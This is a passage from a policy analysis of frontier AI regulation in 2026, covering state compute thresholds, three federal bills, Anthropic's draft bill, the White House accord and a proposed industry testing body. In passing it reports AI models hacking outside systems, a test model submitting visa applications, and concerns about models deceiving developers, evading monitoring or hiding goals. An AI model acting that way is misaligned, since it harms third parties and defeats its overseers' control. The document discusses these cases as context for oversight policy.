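The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed would have required large developers to have an independent auditor check their safety protocols every year, to publish a redacted summary and to send a copy to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped this requirement. Large developers must now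 disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to their risk assessments, but the law doesn't seem to require them to use any.

California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither California's nor New York's final law includes them. Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

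### Models that fall below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's training data in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

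Whether SB 53 covers those models depends on the total computation used to train them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by moving work from one stage to another. Suppose it uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to teach a model to predict text, then 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does.

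Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. So it seems that SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases most of its 2026 models, although it may choose to.

Anthropic itself probably still counts as a frontier developer. One model above the threshold is enough, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. Anthropic would then still need a safety framework, but the duties tied to a particular frontier model wouldn't apply to its smaller models.

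McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold might not have covered the incident either, because a break-in that injures nobody would usually fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, whatever the size of the model.

The gap is also likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, and another modest gain in efficiency would put that model below the threshold, though it would be just as dangerous.

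### Compute, revenue or capability

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses, for large developers' models. California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes, but changing the threshold will take a new law.

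Legislators could also base duties on a company's revenue or on what its model can do. The four invented cases below show how much the choice matters. In these cases, the capability threshold is the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

| Developer and model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | $500 million revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, efficient flagship trained with 9 × 10²⁵, strong at hacking | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
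| Startup with $20 million in revenue, 2 × 10²⁵, weak at hacking | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales, 3 × 10²⁶, strong at hacking | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company, small customer-service model, 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A developer can predict before training whether it will cross a compute threshold. A revenue threshold spares small firms and is easy to check against a company's accounts, but it misses the laboratory in the third row, which has no sales. New York's original law would probably have caught that laboratory because it defined large developers by compute. The amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

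A capability threshold classifies all four cases correctly, but only if somebody has tested the models, so regulators can't use it by itself to decide who must run tests. One solution is to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need quick screening tests, and the results of those tests to decide which need a full evaluation. Revenue could then determine how much paperwork a company has to do, without exempting a dangerous model.

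Kaplan's data also support measuring the finished model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of capability, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new models.

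### The road to three federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also defined an incident more broadly than state laws did, so a developer might have to report one before anybody was hurt. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring.

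On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the part on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, this version would have required large developers to have independent audits. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

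*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. On 29 September, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have required review of advanced models. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection prevents this, so the failure shows little about how many senators support mandatory review.

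By early December, the choice in Congress had narrowed to three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act two weeks after releasing an outline.

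All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Rule for release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
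| Limits on the pace of development | No comparable power | No comparable power | CAISI can set them |

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into a well-defended company network by itself. Under FRONTIER, which contains no binding federal safety standards, the developer could release it unless the government stepped in. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff could use it.

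SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a model broke into a real website during a badly configured test, as several did in 2026, the website's owner could claim compensation from the developer. CAISI could also require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

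They consider SAFE the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, regular testing would begin around September 2028, by which time developers might have released several more generations of models.

The choice between government and independent testers also affects cost. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $15 million a year at $250,000 per evaluator, one and a half times CAISI's current budget. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit, prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers because methods can then change faster than the law (statement in Capitol Releases). Competition could help with speed and price, but it would also reward lenient verifiers unless the regulator inspected them or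 assigned them to developers.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a harm the bill covers would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

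The dispute was mostly about when the government could act. Anthropic's draft would have let it block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California uses similar numbers to decide which risks a company must assess, but using them to limit when officials can intervene sets a much higher bar. If testers thought a model would probably help somebody make a biological weapon within two years, the risk would be foreseeable but arguably not imminent, and the government might have to allow the release.

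*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic had already told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies, which it had been urging on federal and state lawmakers since June. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

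Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further than the leaked draft. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

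If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would stop it from using that model to write code or design experiments for its successor until 30 May. Evaluators would have those three months to look for sabotage or hidden goals that the model could pass on to its successor. A model used to build its successor can do this kind of damage even if it is never on sale, so a rule about public release wouldn't help. The wait would be hard to enforce because inspectors would need to know which model the company's researchers were using, and the law would need a way to measure "much stronger".

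That is one reason for placing evaluators inside companies. Anthropic already plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A law would extend this arrangement to companies that don't want it and stop developers from withdrawing access after an unwelcome report.

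### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and, for example, makes them so expensive to follow that smaller rivals can't compete. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his earlier, more specific complaint about the October draft. Some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, he wrote, but its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

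This objection has some merit. At 400 trillion operations a second and $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. That is roughly in line with Anthropic's 2025 statement, quoted by Willison, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars and wasn't a 10²⁶-operation model. The price will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year.

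McCandlish replies that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do. This is a fair response to the claim that Anthropic chose the number to suit itself, but the same duty can cost Anthropic more in total and still hurt a small company more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 6% for one with $10 million.

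A revenue threshold can address most of this problem. Anthropic says its proposal is for large developers, so Sacks's objection is strongest if the final text defines "large" loosely or never updates the definition.

Groups that don't sell AI models have also called for mandatory testing. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Like Sacks, these groups are suspicious of rules written by AI companies, but they want the government to write stricter ones.

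### Whether federal law should override state law

Congress can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, or set minimum requirements that states can exceed. If a federal law required an audit every two years and California required one every year, companies would still need annual audits under a federal minimum, but preemption would cancel California's rule. If Congress preempted state laws and imposed only weak federal duties, companies could have fewer obligations than before.

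Companies that sell nationwide would prefer one set of rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, but its October 2026 draft would have overridden some of them in exchange for federal duties.

The case for a single standard is weak based on the frontier laws passed so far, at least those in California and New York. The two laws' definitions largely match, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by sending most reports within 72 hours and emergency reports within 24. The case would be stronger if states began to require different tests or separate approvals for the same model.

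State attorneys general have opposed a federal override of state AI laws. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 urged Congress to reject the ten-year ban, and the Senate later removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A group of 36 wrote to Congress that November when the idea returned. Attorneys general enforce these laws, so an override would take away some of their powers, but they also argued that states were responding to harms Congress had not addressed.

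The Trump administration has sided with the companies. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order doesn't itself override any law, so companies should assume that the California and New York requirements still apply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the administration's opposition stems from concern that overregulation would slow AI development.

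While states have passed frontier AI laws, proposals in Congress would have limited states' power to regulate AI. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and it could have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

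None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Leaving those laws in place also avoids a serious risk in a bill like SAFE. If Congress cancelled state laws at once but delayed the federal duties by 18 months, frontier developers would face almost no binding rules in the meantime.

Leaving state laws in place may make the proposals harder to pass. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte, who co-wrote both earlier versions that would have overridden state laws, hasn't formally joined the new FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to overcome a veto.

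## The White House accord of September 2026

Leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the same day that one senator's objection stopped a bill on mandatory review. They promised to put internal controls on their models, have staff check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and report to a committee of the board. President Trump, who also signed, called the accord "morally binding".

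The accord covers today's frontier models, not just future systems cleverer than people. Its name is less significant than it sounds because, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### How the accord came about

The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft around before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win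 over the other guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

Both men had commercial reasons to prefer a light agreement. Meta had refused to sign the EU code of practice a year earlier. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train AI models, so it could lose sales if they slowed down, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had urged that month. But the industry was under pressure to act. Several developers had admitted that their models had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

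Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei signed for their companies, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and it isn't clear why. Both companies had accepted the White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks after the lunch.

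### The four commitments

The accord's text is one page long, and the signatures are on another. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

Each company promises "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means how closely a model does what its developer intends. The controls apply during training as well as after release. The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch for.

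Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Read literally, it is the strictest promise in the accord, because a single break-in would breach it. The promise to monitor capabilities is much looser, because it doesn't commit a company to any particular test before release or to holding a model back after a bad result. A developer could find that its model helps novices make a chemical weapon and still launch it, unless the company itself decided that it had to fix the problem.

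The next commitment is to "empower an internal team" that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any faults are fixed. But the accord doesn't list the team's powers, such as delaying a release or taking a complaint past a manager to the board. If the team can only give advice, executives might ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

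Companies must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. This is firmer than the Seoul commitments, which let a company involve no outsiders as long as it said so. However, the auditor checks the controls and doesn't necessarily test the model.

The accord commits AI auditors only to checking that a control operates as the company intended. Auditors of company accounts often also check whether a control is well designed. For example, an AI company might give staff five days to review each alert about a model leaving its test environment. An auditor samples 200 alerts, finds that staff reviewed 196 of them in time, and reports that the control is operating as intended. The control is still nearly useless if a model can do serious damage in five hours.

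Finally, an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees this work, receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which a safety team can't do. How independent they are in practice depends on who can dismiss them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. The commitment isn't new for OpenAI, whose board has had a safety committee with the power to delay releases since 2024. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's other steps, or had promised to.

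The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Because the executive order on an industry standards body has stalled, these meetings are the main way six separate sets of controls could become one. According to the text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

### What the text leaves undefined

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The table supports his objection by listing, for each point, the least demanding interpretation a reluctant company could defend.

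| Undefined point | Least demanding interpretation |
|---|---|
| Which models are "frontier" models | Only the company's single most powerful one |
| What standard the controls must meet | Whatever the company has written down |
| What the auditor may see | Policies and interviews, but not the model |
| How often the auditor must check | Once |
| What the company must publish | Nothing |
| How quickly it must fix a problem | At its own pace |

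An audit on these terms would fall short of even the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, which includes queries to several versions of a model. Another company could go much further than the table and give an auditor full access. The company that allowed only the minimal audit and the one that gave full access could both truthfully say they had kept the accord, so a customer or rival could learn little from that statement.

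For Nvidia, much depends on the definition of a frontier model. The company is best known for its chips but also publishes open-weight models. If none of them counts as a frontier model, signing commits Nvidia to very little. If some do, Nvidia can monitor them during training but not after other people have downloaded them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Clayton's vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive; and Andrew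 Ferguson, the FTC chairman.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force also decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber and infrastructure risks, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

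Michael's job is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. That week, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Officials could use such a system to learn about failures between audits, but participants in the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so a company's duty to report is based mainly on the leaders' warning.

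Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Clayton is now also filling in as cyber director, and so holds both of the offices that were meant to lead the group.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on one. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the White House published that evening.

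| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 (an aim only) |

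The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check. An auditor who starts early could point out gaps in a draft, but one who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves unclear whether all six companies must meet the same minimum or each can set its own.

The companies also have no deadline for finishing an audit, which is a more serious gap. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit takes a few weeks to a few months. A board committee that meets in late January may therefore have no auditor's report to read. The Force's 120 days end less than two weeks later, so officials may have to decide how well self-policing works before seeing any results from it.

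The auditor's job may also have changed. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean continuous testing of the models or just be loose wording.

None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by early December. Anthropic might try to count METR as its auditor, because METR already has staff working inside the company and the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. But METR's long assessment there in the autumn wasn't mainly about whether Anthropic's controls work.

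The companies will probably meet most of the December deadlines. All six kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, although xAI was late with its final version. Hiring an auditor by a set date is a similar promise, since it is fairly cheap and outsiders can easily check that it was done if the company names the auditor.

### What a short voluntary text gains

The argument for the accord is that fewer companies would have signed a stricter text. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to". Of the six signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call, and Meta and xAI had rejected all or part of the EU code. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other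 questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The signatures have some value in the two-company example. A developer that is willing to test if its rivals do can now see that several of its closest rivals have accepted the same four commitments, and will soon see which have hired an auditor. The companies and the government took only nine weeks to agree on the dates in the December timetable, which suggests that a vague text can become more precise fairly quickly.

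All six companies that signed the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise to halt, so the accord didn't win over any company that had refused all such pledges. It has far fewer signatories than the Seoul commitments and contains no promise to halt. It adds a firmer commitment to outside scrutiny, a role for the board and a group of officials who ask about progress. These additions are useful, but they amount to much less than the list of signatures suggests.

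Critics of the accord focus on the lack of enforcement. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

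Pascal's "only" seems too strong, because developers have voluntarily fixed flaws that government testers found, and an auditor's findings could lead to similar fixes. But his argument applies well to a company that would lose money by fixing a flaw it knows about. Moral pressure works badly on such a company, especially if nobody outside knows about the flaw.

The accord could also do harm by taking the place of a law. After the signing, David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from proposing stricter rules, but it gives Trump an argument for vetoing them.

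### Whether a public promise can have legal force

A court probably wouldn't treat the accord as a contract. Its terms are vague, the companies got nothing definite in return, and Trump described it as a moral obligation. But laws against deception apply to what a company tells investors, customers and government buyers about how it keeps the accord.

**Securities law** punishes false statements that matter to investors. If a company announced that an auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had refused, investors who lost money could sue. If the company had only promised to hire an auditor and then didn't, they would have to show that it never intended to. Companies are usually not liable for general statements of good intentions. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the code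 was aspirational.

More specific claims carry more risk. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over how its website described its security practices. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the part about the website go ahead. The agency dropped the case in 2025, so a company's exposure also depends on who is running the agency.

Anthropic has to be especially careful because it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company's registration statement for such a sale contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a first public offering. But any damages would go to investors who lost money, not to people harmed by a model.

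**Consumer law** covers promises that mislead customers. The accord commits companies to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which would make it harder for them to argue that customers weren't meant to rely on the accord. In 2012 the FTC accused Google, one of the signatories, of misleading Safari users about tracking, and cited its membership of an advertising group whose voluntary code required members to disclose how they used data. Google paid a $22.5 million fine, which the FTC could seek because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

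The FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case over the accord. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. The FTC's chairman is also one of the Force's vice chairs, so he would be suing a company for breaking an accord he helps oversee.

States could act instead. In 2002, California's highest court allowed an activist to sue Nike for allegedly false public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Private plaintiffs in such cases must now show that they lost money or property, but the state's attorney general doesn't have to. More directly, California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a large developer writes the accord's commitments into the safety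 framework that SB 53 requires, it is legally bound to follow them, though the penalties are small.

The accord could also affect lawsuits about accidents. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. In a future negligence case, a victim could cite the accord as evidence of the precautions that leading developers consider reasonable. A court wouldn't have to accept it as the standard, and its vague wording would make it easier for the developer to argue that it had complied.

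**Procurement** would be the simplest way to make the promise binding, because the government could write it into its contracts without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Future contracts could require an annual external audit, list what the auditor must see and let the government end the contract if the company refuses. These terms would have less effect on a company that sells little to the government.

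A contractor that knowingly lies about meeting such a requirement can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. If a missing audit made a $40 million service worth $5 million less, the company could owe $15 million, plus a penalty for each false bill. But the requirement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay, so the case would be much weaker if officials knew the developer had skipped its audit but kept paying. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money, though the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss the suit.

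## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

On 14 July 2026, eleven weeks before the White House accord, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent US body to test frontier models before release. He wanted AI companies to pay for most of it and the federal government to oversee it. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to launch a version without government oversight.

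### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body that would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether its weights were public. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

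Developers would advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before release in the US. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, or by when. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio's demand for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. Bengio is right to ask for one, because a developer that dislikes mandatory testing could keep delaying it by finding flaws in the tests. A fixed date, or a named official with the power to decide, would make the move to mandatory testing more credible.

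Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* links his proposal to a dispute in June, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A developer in that position might well prefer a 30-day test with known rules.

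### The aviation and nuclear alternatives

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had published their own plans shortly before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans, each of which borrows from an existing regulator.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
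| Who would run it | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A federal agency | A US-led international forum |
| Power at the start | Voluntary tests before release | Blocking a release immediately | Certifying countries, companies and safety standards |
| Main pressure on developers | Access to the US market, at a later stage | Federal law | Access to frontier models and markets |

The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. An agency with that power over AI could stop a dangerous model on its first day, but it would need a law from Congress and many experts. Public control also doesn't end dependence on industry. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of its checks, and Congress tightened that system in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

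The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. If it finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself. Altman's forum would have more leverage because it could cut a country or company off from American models. That threat is weaker against China, which has strong models of its own.

Hassabis's plan requires the least from the government, which may explain its wide support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who later accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, thought it was better than direct federal regulation.

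### How FINRA works

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. FINRA examines each member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often.

When a customer complains that a broker traded without permission, FINRA can demand the firm's records and question its staff under oath. If it finds a violation and the broker won't settle, the case goes to a panel, usually of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the broker or bar them from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

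The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules and can change them. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress widened the SEC's authority over self-regulators in 1975, after experience showed gaps in their work. An AI body that followed the same path might start as an industry project and end up as something close to a government agency.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones. Critics still consider FINRA too soft on large firms. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. FINRA's largest fine up to 2021 was $57 million, imposed on the trading app Robinhood and equal to about 3% of the firm's revenue that year.

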